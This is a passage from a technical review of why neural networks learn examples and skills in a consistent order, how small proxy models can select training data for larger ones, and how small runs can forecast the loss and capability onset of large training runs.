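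A stable coarse order requires only that typical learning times are far enough apart. There are several theories about what spreads them out.

### Simple functions first

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, propose that a network starts with a simple rule and moves on to more complex ones. They measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could explain. If *F* is the network's answer, *L* the linear classifier's answer and *Y* the correct label, the explained part is

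μ = I(*F*; *Y*) − I(*F*; *Y* | *L*).

The first term is the information that the network's answer gives about the label. The second is the information it still gives to someone who already knows the linear classifier's answer. If the second term is 0, the linear classifier explains all of the network's success.

On several two-way tasks, such as telling animals from objects in CIFAR-10, a linear classifier explained most of the network's success until the network performed as well as the linear classifier. At that point on one task, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's information, compared with 31% for a random classifier of the same quality. The network kept what it had in common with the linear classifier as it learned more complex rules.

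This theory predicts that networks with different seeds will learn the same images early if one linear classifier is clearly the best. If several are equally good, Nakkiran and colleagues say the starting weights may determine which one the network learns. They also let the meaning of "complex" depend on the architecture, which makes the theory hard to refute after the linear stage.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) argues for a more extreme version, in which networks ignore complex features altogether if a simple one is enough. It used images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, either of which was enough to determine the label. The networks' answers depended only on the digit. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, on the same task, networks generally do use the photograph,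 if only the top-ranked components are counted as their important features.

Compression offers a more precise definition of simplicity. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) add the bits needed to describe a rule to the bits needed to correct its errors on the data. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.3 bits per example to correct, while a complex one takes 1,000 bits to describe and 0.1 bits per example to correct. The complex rule gives the shorter total only with more than 4,500 examples. Across increasingly large training sets, networks tested on a partly artificial benchmark switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor. The order within a single training run could be different.

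### Simple statistics first

A network can also learn in stages without its function becoming more complex. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained a single artificial neuron to separate two groups of points. Its boundary was always straight, but the direction of the boundary at first depended only on the average position of each group. The direction later also depended on how the coordinates varied together (their covariance), and finally on finer details of the groups' shapes.

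To look for such stages in larger networks, they made three imitations of CIFAR-10. The crudest matched only the average and covariance of the pixels in each category, and the other two were increasingly realistic. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version and tested it on real images. For about the first 50 steps, training on the crudest imitation worked as well as training on real images. The same was true of the other two for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Four other architectures, including a vision transformer, also learned from increasingly detailed statistics. Repeated runs started from the same weights, though, so this study doesn't test whether the starting weights matter.

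In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real images and tested them on altered ones. For example, they edited photographs from one category so that their average and covariance matched those of another. Early in training, one network assigned the edited photographs to the new category more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. This tendency later faded. Model size had little effect on these learning curves.

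The same theory predicts the n-gram phases of language models. If each token is represented as a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own place, the average of the entry for "red" is how often "red" occurs. The average product of the entry for "red" at one position and the entry for "wine" at the next is how often "red wine" occurs. Belrose and colleagues prove that n-gram frequencies are equivalent to such averages of products, called moments, so a model that learns simple statistics first learns short n-grams first.

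They also tested Pythia models on artificial text that matched real text only in its word frequencies, or only in its frequencies of word pairs. The models' loss on this text reached a low between about training steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The second fall probably occurred because the models had begun to infer the statistics from the text they were given. The random seed had very little effect on these curves.

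Only an informal argument explains why simple statistics should come first. A Taylor expansion gives the expected loss as a series with one term for each moment. At the start of training, the terms for higher moments are much smaller, so gradient descent can reduce the loss more by fitting the lower ones. But Refinetti and colleagues note that a related argument, which expands the network around its starting weights, becomes inaccurate early in training, while their most realistic imitation of the data kept working for much longer. The theory also predicts little about order within a stage, such as which pairs of words a model learns first, though it does predict that the model learns pairs before triples.

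### Frequent skills first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that what a model knows consists of separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A model either has a given quantum or doesn't, and it learns the most useful ones first. They assume that the *k*-th quantum is relevant to a share of examples

*pₖ* ∝ *k*^−(α+1),

and that each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount whenever it is relevant. Once a model has learned the first *n* quanta, its remaining removable loss is then proportional to *n*^−α. This could explain why average loss falls smoothly as models grow, even if each skill appears suddenly.

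If the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/*pₖ*, all seeds should learn the quanta in the same order. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, a small model stops earlier in the sequence than a large one.

The theory also suggests that seeds should disagree mostly about the order of neighboring quanta that are learned late. With α = 0.4, the second quantum takes 2.6 times as long to learn as the first, but the 101st takes only 1.4% longer than the 100th. If learning times vary independently by 10% between seeds, the first two almost never swap places, but the 100th and 101st swap about 46% of the time.

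Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks that differed mainly in frequency. Each task was to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. Networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, and learned each one quite suddenly. Results from networks of different widths were noisier, possibly because the starting weights influenced which tasks each network learned.

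Real text fits the model less well. The researchers found that predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that each token depends on several quanta and so has no single learning time.

A mathematical model can also predict the right order but the wrong times. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model in which the time to learn the *n*-th skill is proportional to *n* under adaptive optimisers, which adjust the size of each weight's updates. With α = 0.4, the tenth skill would take 10 times as long as the first instead of 25 times. The paper reports that the Domino model's prediction of how loss falls with size and training time seems closer to published results, but it doesn't claim that the model fully describes them.

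### Parts before wholes

The quantization model treats skills as independent, but a network may need one skill to learn another. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) formalises this with the leap, the largest number of new inputs a network must find at once. Suppose only three of many inputs matter. If the target is *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, the network can find *x*₁ first, then *x*₂, then *x*₃, so the leap is 1. If the target is only *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, the network must find all three inputs together, so the leap is 3.

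By analogy, a search for three inputs among 100 has to consider up to 161,700 combinations if the inputs can only be found together, but at most 100 + 99 + 98 = 297 candidates if they can be found one at a time. The paper conjectures that training time grows as a power of the number of inputs, with an exponent that depends on the leap, and proves a version of this for certain two-layer networks with random inputs.

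Dependencies between skills would produce the same partial order in every seed and at every size, as long as the networks solve the task in the same way, but they wouldn't determine the order of unrelated skills. A different architecture can remove a dependency, as Olsson and colleagues' modified attention keys did for induction heads. Some models learned composite tasks before the parts of those tasks, but this doesn't clearly refute the dependency explanation, because the models may have used shortcuts.

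### What the data decides and what the seed decides

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) helps explain when starting weights matter. It defines a simple solution as one that needs few units, which can be neurons, image filters or attention heads. The best solution for a narrow network usually becomes a saddle in a wider one, a place where the loss is flat but some directions still lead downhill. A wide network with small starting weights can move from one saddle to the next, using one or a few more units each time.

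In linear networks, the strengths of the patterns in the data separate these stages. In some other networks, including a simplified form of attention, the starting weights do. The simplest example is a weight *v* that grows at the rate *v*², so that

*v*(*t*) = 1/(1/*v*₀ − *t*).

If two such weights start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is only at 0.08 when the first reaches 1. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the second would be at 0.9.

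Even so, the seed may decide only which unit learns next, not what it learns. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) finds that, in a similar simplified attention layer, each newly active head learns the strongest remaining pattern in the data. Networks with different seeds could therefore learn the same patterns in the same order, but with different heads.

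Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations that making all the patterns equally strong removes the later plateaus in linear networks but only shortens them in simplified attention. Adding units also shortens the plateaus in simplified attention but has little effect in linear networks. Large random starting weights generally remove the stages in both. Their analysis of the training path covers only two-layer networks. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) prove that for deep networks with small starting weights, the best route away from the first saddle also favours simple weights in the later layers. Their proof covers only this first step.

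In another simplified model, *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds that the weights that determine which tokens an attention head attends to stay close to zero throughout the first stage of training. A head in that state attends to all earlier tokens about equally, which may be one reason language models learn to use the identities of earlier words before they learn to use their order.

### Telling the explanations apart

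The four explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Across seeds | Across architectures | Across sizes | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple functions first | Same order, unless several simple rules work equally well | Same order if the same functions are simple for both | Larger models go on to more complex functions | Networks reliably learn images that need a complex rule before those that a simple rule can classify |
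| Simple statistics first | Same stages | Same stages | Same early stages | Networks use a complicated statistic before an equally informative difference in averages |
| Frequent skills first | Same order, except among skills of similar frequency | Same order if the skills are equally hard for both | Larger models get further down the same list | A rare skill reliably comes before a common one that is equally useful and equally hard |
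| Parts before wholes | Parts always first, unrelated skills in any order | Same order if both use the same parts | Same dependencies | A network performs a skill before it has a part that the skill relies on |

Several of these causes may operate together, and they are hard to separate in ordinary data. For example, a network might learn common words early because they are frequent or because word frequencies are the simplest statistic of a text. In the linear network, a pattern's strength depends partly on how often it occurs and partly on how many outputs it affects.

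No single cause explains all the evidence. Frequency matters, since adding rare constructions to the training text improved a model's grammar, but it can't explain the order in which networks learned equally common categories of small mammal. Image statistics alone can't explain why AdaBoost learned in a different order.

An experiment could separate the effects of frequency and dependency by making a composite skill common in the training data while keeping separate examples of its parts rare. If only frequency matters, the network should learn the composite before its parts. If the network has to build the composite from its parts, the parts should still appear first inside the network.

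## Small models as judges of data difficulty for larger ones

If the same examples are difficult for models of different sizes, a small model's difficulty ranking should help researchers choose training data for a large one. Researchers call the small model the proxy and the large one the target. The idea is easy to test, and developers have a practical reason to do so because training a large model on poorly chosen data is expensive.

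### The procedure and its cost

For a language model, the procedure usually has five steps:

1. Train the proxy on a random sample of the documents.
2. Run the finished proxy on all the other documents and record a score for each, such as its perplexity.
3. Rank the documents by score and keep one slice: the easiest, the middle or the hardest.
4. Train the target from scratch on that slice.
5. Train another copy of the target on randomly chosen documents, and compare the two.

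For a fair comparison, the copy in step 5 should also get some extra training, to make up for the computation spent on the proxy. This is usually a small amount. Training takes about 6 operations per weight and token, and scoring takes about 2, because it doesn't involve computing any gradients. Suppose a proxy with 100 million weights trains on 2 billion tokens and then scores 100 billion, and a target with 3 billion weights trains on the best 50 billion:

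| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the proxy | 6 × 10⁸ × (2 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Scoring the documents | 2 × 10⁸ × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training the target | 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹⁰) = 9 × 10²⁰ |

Using the proxy takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, or 2.4% of the compute needed to train the target. Scoring accounts for 94% of this, so training the proxy on five times as much text would only raise the total to 2.9%. The control model should get about 1.2 billion extra tokens.

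### Why a useful ranking needn't be a shared learning order

A proxy can select good data even if it learns the examples in a rather different order from the target. To keep the harder half of a dataset, it only has to put most examples on the correct side of the midpoint, and the order within each half doesn't matter. If the two models' difficulty scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the proxy's half will contain two-thirds of the examples in the target's half, compared with one-half by chance.

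The score also usually comes from a proxy model that has finished training, so it measures how difficult a document still is at that point, not when the model learned it. And selection may help simply by removing text that would be useless to any model.

A failed selection is just as hard to interpret, because the proxy and the target may agree perfectly on which examples are hardest, but those examples may be bad training data. Comparing the proxy's selection with the target's own is therefore more informative than comparing it only with a random one.

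### Choosing images

In *Selection via Proxy* (2019), Coleman, Yeh and colleagues used small networks to choose training data for larger ones. For CIFAR-10, their target was ResNet164 (1.7 million weights) and their smallest proxy was ResNet20 (0.27 million). One of their scores was Toneva and colleagues' count of how often a network forgets an image. ResNet164 did about as well when trained on the half of the images that ResNet20 forgot most as when trained on all of them. The whole process took 2 hours and 20 minutes, 1.6 times as fast as training ResNet164 on the full dataset.

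The proxies' selections were at least as good as ResNet164's own. Rankings from networks of different depths also correlated about as well as rankings from two runs of the same network, so depth seems to have affected the ranking little more than the seed did.

Selection worked less well on larger datasets. On ImageNet, removing many images made the target (ResNet-50) less accurate, whether the proxy (ResNet-18) or the target itself was used to choose them. Selection by forgetting events still beat random selection. When the target trained on 60% of the images, its error was 27.1% if they were selected using the proxy, 26.7% if they were selected using the target and 28.0% if they were selected at random.

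On Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict a rating from one to five stars, selection made things worse. Coleman and colleagues kept the 40% of reviews about which a model was least certain:

| Model that chose the reviews | Target's error |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 38.4% |
| fastText, a very simple classifier | 39.0% |
| VDCNN9, a smaller version of the target | 41.1% |
| VDCNN29, the target itself | 42.7% |

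The target model's own choice was the worst, possibly because the most uncertain reviews are ambiguous, and even a careful reader couldn't tell whether the reviewer gave three stars or four. Since the target failed too, the proxies' failure here isn't evidence that small and large models disagree about difficulty.

### Choosing text by perplexity

Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, followed the five steps above, except that they didn't give the control model extra training. Their proxy had 125 million weights and trained on 26 billion tokens, and their targets had 1 and 3 billion weights. They tested the targets on 33 tasks and rescaled the scores so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Keeping half the documents gave these averages for the smaller target:

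| Corpus | No selection | Lowest perplexity | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 13.7 | 9.6 | 13.5 | 15.6 |
| Dolma | 13.8 | 13.0 | 15.4 | 14.5 |

The hardest half was best for the Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text, and the middle half was best for Dolma, which is mostly web pages. Using the middle half of the Pile would have been slightly worse than not selecting at all.

These gains may be a little too high, since the researchers picked the best slice using the same tasks. The larger target model is a cleaner test because they had already chosen the slices. Its score rose from 18.6 to 20.7 on the Pile and from 19.2 to 19.8 on Dolma.

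The larger target also matched the final score of the version trained without selection in 31% fewer steps on the Pile and 12% fewer on Dolma (speedups of 1.45 and 1.14 times). By the arithmetic above, the proxy would have used about 5% as much compute as the target's full training, so selection saved compute overall. For the smaller target, the proxy would have used roughly a fifth as much compute as full training, while selection saved a little under a quarter, so the net saving is small unless several models use the same scores.

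Perplexity depends on the kind of text as well as its difficulty. In the Pile, selection nearly doubled the share of general web text and cut the shares of biomedical papers, scientific preprints and code to a third or less. The larger target model's average score on tasks such as arithmetic and logic fell from 4.9 to 2.9, although its overall average rose. So part of the benefit may come from a different mixture of sources rather than from a good ranking within each source.

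Loss would have been a misleading way to judge the selection. The smaller target's perplexity on held-out text from the full Pile worsened from 7.83 to 8.51, even though the model did better on the tasks.

This complicates an earlier finding that larger proxies choose better data. *When Less is More* (2023) compared text selection by models with between 124 million and 52 billion parameters. Text chosen by the largest model led to a perplexity 2.2% lower than the best result with the smallest. That is a modest gain for a model about 400 times as large, but perplexity may not reflect the gain on actual tasks.

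### Grouping examples by their learning curves

In *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024) used a small model's loss over the course of training to choose data for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a specialised dataset. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 70 million weights on 262,040 mathematics problems and recorded its loss on each problem at many points during training. They then sorted the problems into 100 groups by the similarity of their loss curves and took about the same number from each group, or the whole group if it was too small.

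A Pythia model with 410 million weights did better when trained on 30,000 problems chosen in this way, or 11% of the total, than on the full dataset. It trained for the same number of steps either way, so the method saved data but not training time. Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights from a different developer, averaged 57.3% accuracy with 50,000 chosen problems, 54.1% with 50,000 random ones and 57.7% with the full dataset.

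Several methods that rank problems by difficulty did worse than random selection. Choosing problems of middling perplexity gave Phi-2 an average of only 52.5%, even though Phi-2 itself computed the perplexities. With only 30,000 problems, none of the rival methods beat random selection when the target model was Pythia.

The grouping method requires less agreement between models than a ranking does. Problems with similar curves in the small model must also have similar curves in the large one, but the shapes of the curves and the order of the groups can differ between the two models. Yang and colleagues prove that problems in the same group affect the large model similarly, but their proof assumes that each problem's curve is similar in both models. Xia and colleagues found that tokens that had settled in small OPT models had generally settled in larger ones too, which makes this assumption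 plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

The groups also tended to contain problems on a single topic. Sampling them equally gives rare topics more weight, so the method may work mainly because it produces a balanced dataset. For their largest target model, which has 7 billion parameters, the researchers report results for the half of the data that the method selected and for all of it, but not for a random half.

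### Where a small model's ranking fails

A small proxy model can't rank examples that are all far beyond its ability. Suppose it has a loss of 4 per token both on a correct proof and on the same proof with its lines shuffled, while a larger model has a loss of 2 on the correct proof and 3.5 on the shuffled one. The proxy's scores don't distinguish the two proofs, so if both are near the cutoff, the choice is arbitrary. This matters most for the hardest material, which may be what a large model has left to learn.

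Noise can also be mistaken for useful difficulty. A document's loss is the sum of a part that no model could remove and a part that a model could still learn to remove. A list of random telephone numbers and an advanced physics text might both have a loss of 5, but only the physics text is worth training on further.

*BLADE* (2026) offers both problems as an explanation for a large gap between a proxy and its target. A target with 7 billion weights scored 32.3 on average with randomly selected tokens, 37.2 with tokens selected by a proxy with 1.1 billion weights, and 43.8 with tokens it selected itself. The proxy therefore provided about 43% of the gain that the target got by selecting its own tokens. The paper suggests that the proxy rejected as noise text that was "hard but learnable" for the larger model.

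One of the methods Yang and colleagues tested selects examples by how much a model's loss on them falls during training. This should help filter out noise, which shouldn't become much easier, but Phi-2 averaged only 48.7% with this method, well below random selection. A large fall in loss shows that an example was learnable, but not that it adds anything the other examples don't.

The best slice also changes with the amount of training. When Ankner and colleagues trained their smaller target on five times as many tokens, the benefit of selection fell slightly on the Pile (from 1.9 points to 1.7) but nearly halved on Dolma (from 1.5 to 0.8). If the corpus is small, discarding half of it means repeating the rest twice as often. Selection stopped helping when training without it would have taken more than two passes through the full corpus.

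Differences between model families can matter more than size. In *SPICE* (2026), Qwen2 7B benefited less from fine-tuning on data selected by Llama 2 7B, a model of the same size, than on data it selected itself. But when small models from the target's own family selected a tenth of the data, targets with 70 billion weights or more did at least as well with that tenth as with the full dataset.

*Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) also found a problem when moving between model families. Data selected with a Qwen model gave no clear advantage when the target was Llama-3.2-3B. The advantage became clear when the researchers kept the mixture chosen with Qwen but recalculated the value of each example using Llama. This suggests that broad proportions carry over between models more easily than judgements about single examples, though the evidence is only five runs on one target.

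*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) built proxies of various sizes from the target models. Larger proxies generally selected better data, but on some tests a proxy's selection was better for the target than the target's own. A proxy can therefore find useful data without agreeing closely with the target.

### Whether data affects small and large models alike

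We can also ask whether a change in the training data affects small and large models in the same way, which is a separate question from whether they agree on difficulty. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models with 40 to 760 million weights on ten datasets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and the other four from data selection methods. For each of six tests, they correlated the losses of the small models with those of the largest across the ten datasets.

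The correlation was generally high for models with 57 million weights, which used 175 times less computation than the largest. For models with 40 million weights, which used 370 times less computation than the largest, it remained high on four tests but was weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Correlations measured on only ten datasets are imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.9, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.98.

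A proxy could be informative even when it couldn't do the task. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most likely continuation of a scene, small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still rose and fell with those of the largest model. This is possible because a dataset can make the correct answer more probable without making it the model's first choice. Agreement also held for most individual HellaSwag questions but was less consistent for individual SQuAD questions.

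Choosing individual documents was harder than predicting the effect of whole datasets. Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies with 125 to 760 million weights to estimate how much each document would help on a test, then trained the largest model on the selected documents. Every proxy's selection was much better than a random one, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used a quarter of the largest model's computation. The correlations across datasets weakened only at a much larger gap in computation, perhaps because ten datasets from different sources differ much more than two documents from the same source.

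Khaddaj and colleagues estimated how much each training image raises or lowers an image classifier's loss on a given test image. Adding up the estimates for any subset of the training images gives a prediction of the loss after training on that subset. On ImageNet, predictions from the largest network's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.21 with its actual losses, and predictions from networks up to 1,000 times smaller had a correlation of at least 0.19 with those same losses. The small networks were therefore almost as useful as the large one for predicting its losses, but none of the networks predicted them well. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low correlations to both the estimation method and the randomness of training.

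### Choosing a whole corpus

Developers often need to decide between complete corpora, and here small runs are fairly reliable. For Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, the question was how often a small model picks the better of two. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on each of 25 corpora with three seeds, 1,050 models in all. Their measure is the share of pairs of corpora for which the small models predict which one will be better for the largest:

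decision accuracy = (number of pairs with the correct winner) / (number of pairs).

Models with 150 million weights correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better for the largest model in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Corpora were judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. If the scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the small and large models. With 25 corpora there are 300 pairs, so about 60 of the predictions would be wrong. Some of these errors come from random variation between training runs rather than the difference in size. Even for the largest model, the standard deviation between seeds on some corpora was as high as 2 percentage points on most of the tests.

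Every model trained on 100 tokens per weight, so a run with 150 million weights takes 0.15², or about 2.3%, of the compute of a run with 1 billion. Testing all 25 corpora at the smaller size would take a little over half the compute of one run at the larger size.

The model size needed to predict which corpora would be best varied widely between tests. Very small models were enough for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but HellaSwag needed much larger ones. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only unfinished runs of the largest model itself predicted clearly better than chance.

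Predictions improved on several tests when the researchers scored each small model by the probability it assigned to the correct answer. With such measures, decisions were more than 80% accurate for HellaSwag, the MMLU exam questions and two programming tests, using 0.01% of the computation of a full run. A complete run of a model with 10 million weights takes about that much computation. As in Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments, researchers can still use models that can hardly do a task to find which data is better for learning it.

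The training settings can also affect the ranking. If every small run uses the same learning rate, a dataset may rank poorly only because that rate doesn't suit it. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) therefore compared small models' rankings of 23 datasets with the rankings from larger models tuned separately for each dataset, and measured how the agreement varied with the small models' learning rate.

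Magnusson and colleagues trained small models of several sizes on each corpus and tried eight ways of fitting a trend to the results and extending it to 1 billion weights. For the same amount of computation, none of the eight chose corpora more accurately than ranking them by results at a single small size.

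## Forecasting the stages of a large run from small runs

A developer choosing between two corpora only needs to know which is better, but someone planning a single large run wants to know more, such as which skills the model will acquire, when, and how well. If small and large models learn in the same order, it should be possible to predict part of this from small runs.

### Four kinds of forecast

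Suppose a small model learns to copy words, then to form plurals, then to translate, where its accuracy levels off at 70%. It never learns three-step arithmetic. A developer might try to make four forecasts about a larger model from this run:

| Forecast | Example | What it needs besides a shared order |
|---|---|---|
| What comes next | Translation will follow plurals | Nothing |
| When it comes | Translation will appear at 40 billion tokens | An alignment rule, which converts progress in one run into progress in the other |
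| How well the model will do it | Accuracy on translation will reach 95% | A trend in final ability across several sizes |
| What lies beyond the small model | Three-step arithmetic will appear | Some other early sign of the skill |

A small run can't show the order in which a larger model will learn skills that the small model never learns. If the two models share an order, it implies at most that these skills come after the ones the small model learned. If the large model learns 20 such skills, the small run doesn't predict the order within any of the 190 pairs they form.

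### What a rank correlation of 0.79 means

In the comparison of published models by Liu and colleagues, the learning orders of Pythia 410M and Pythia 12B had a rank correlation of 0.79. We can convert this into a share of task pairs that both models learn in the same order. If the learning times behave like a pair of correlated normal variables, without ties, the share is

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, with *r* = 2 sin(πρ/6).

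For ρ = 0.79, *r* is about 0.80 and the share is 80%. A set of 91 tasks has 4,095 pairs, so the small model would get about 830 of them wrong.

Under the same assumptions, most of the errors involve tasks that the small model learned at similar times. The large model would learn the tasks ranked 41st and 51st in the small model in the opposite order about 40% of the time. This falls to 12% for the tasks ranked 25th and 67th, and to less than 1% for those ranked 10th and 82nd. The small model can therefore reliably predict whether a skill comes early or late, but not the order of two skills it learned at similar times.

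Shared failures would make this worse, because tasks that neither model learned tie for last place and raise the correlation. If both models had failed the same 30 tasks out of 100, the small model would correctly order only about 64% of pairs among the other 70, compared with 50% by guessing.

### Putting a date on a skill

The stages of small and large runs could be matched by loss. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tested transformers of several sizes on resuming a sequence from earlier in their input. Larger models learned to do this from fewer training examples, but on one measure all the models improved suddenly at about the same loss, 0.065. On another measure, the smallest model improved at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest. Du and colleagues' results on exam questions suggest that stages can also be matched by loss in language models.

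A developer could then find the loss at which a skill appears in small models, forecast the large model's loss curve, and read off the number of tokens at which the large model should reach that loss. This estimate is less reliable late in training, when loss falls slowly. If loss falls by only 0.05 each time the number of tokens doubles, an error of 0.1 in the threshold makes the predicted number of tokens wrong by a factor of four.

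Training settings can also be used to predict when a capability will appear. For Pythia's batch size and sequence length, the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted predicts that induction heads begin to form at about 0.8 billion tokens. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) found almost no induction in Pythia models at 1.07 billion tokens and strong induction at the next checkpoint, about 2.1 billion. The formula's prediction therefore seems too early by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6, although the two studies define the onset differently.

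The formula also predicts the same onset time for every seed. To predict when induction would appear in individual runs, Howe used the formation of the previous-token head, which an induction head needs. In 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps earlier, and the rank correlation between the two times was 0.977. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

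Before training new models, Howe then fixed the forecast that induction would appear 975 steps after the warning, plus or minus 150. This was correct for all ten seeds of a slightly wider model and for nine of ten on a different artificial language. But halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the warning and induction. Howe replaced the forecast with a proportional rule, that induction appears at about 1.19 times the step of the warning, which was correct for all five new runs.

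The warning can also be false. Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten models that had no way to develop induction. The previous-token head formed in all ten. Knowing that one part forms before another is therefore not enough to predict that the second will form. In this single-author preprint, Howe carefully fixed the predictions in advance, but the models are tiny, and induction is an unusually favourable case because researchers already know what it depends on.

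Early signs of harder skills are less convincing. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) compared Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, measuring roughly how many dimensions their internal activity used on each test. On a logical deduction task, this number collapsed and recovered within the first 1,000 steps, about 49,000 steps before the largest model began to succeed. But it also collapsed at about the same time on seven easier tests, so developers can't use the collapse to predict when a model will learn a particular task.

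### Forecasting loss

Loss is the easiest thing to forecast. The Marin project's Delphi suite has 88 language models, all built with the same recipe. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the team published in advance a forecast of the largest model's final loss that was correct to within 0.2%. That model has 25 billion weights and trained on 600 billion tokens, using about 300 times as much computation as the runs used to make the forecast.

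*Meta Models* (2026) used the same suite to compare forecasting methods and found that their accuracy differed widely, even with the same small runs. On seven larger runs, the Delphi team's forecast had an average error of 0.018 nats, compared with 0.149 for a standard scaling law fitted to the 81 smaller runs. A pretrained prediction network that corrected the scaling law had the lowest average error, 0.009, but its error on the largest run was 0.032.

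Marin has since tried this with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team forecast a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion weights, 16 billion of them active at a time. The model's actual loss was lower than forecast.

Forecasting from small runs works only if those runs are well tuned. In their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights. They couldn't see a scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings per size, but with 256 they could predict the loss of models about ten times as large. For still larger models, the predictions of laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs diverged, mainly because the laws gave different estimates of the loss that no model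 could remove.

Assumptions about irreducible loss can change a practical decision, such as which design to use. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep its internal activity at a steady scale. One design stayed ahead at every size when they assumed that both had the same irreducible loss, but the other eventually overtook it when they let the irreducible losses differ. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) deals with this kind of uncertainty by searching for the most extreme prediction that still fits the small runs acceptably.

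### From loss to test scores

An accurate forecast of loss doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of ability. In the 2025 reanalysis by Lourie and colleagues, 28 of 46 tests didn't improve predictably as loss fell. Performance on those 28 got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or had no clear trend.

The trend also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, performance rose and fell in one project but improved smoothly in another. On CoQA, which tests question answering in conversation, measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages changed which of two training corpora looked better.

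These results are mainly about forecasting how well a model will do. A skill that appears suddenly is hard to extrapolate, but it can still appear at the same point in the learning order for every model. Some of the irregularity may also be avoidable. In one project, BoolQ performance showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend emerged over a wider range.

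Other methods have had more success. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* models accuracy directly from training computation and extrapolates to budgets up to 6.7 times larger. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network on published checkpoints to predict accuracy on 66 tests. Its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for fitted S-shaped curves. But that network also uses the accuracy a model has reached so far, so it forecasts the rest of a run that has already started.

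### Skills that the small model doesn't have

In 2024, researchers found a way to get a signal from models that still perform at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, started from the observation that fine-tuning on a task makes the skill appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data shifts this point further. They described accuracy as

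*A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the model's loss before fine-tuning, *B* is the accuracy of a model without the skill, and *A* is how fast accuracy rises once the loss falls below *E*. They then estimated how the threshold *E* changes with the number of fine-tuning examples *D*:

*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*.

Extending this curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt gives the loss at which an ordinary model should acquire the skill.

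Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They could predict successfully from models that used less computation than the first model to show the skill: 4.3 times less on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, and about 2 times less on the other two tests. This is weaker evidence than a forecast fixed in advance, because the results were already available from existing models and the researchers compared several versions of their formula on the same tests.

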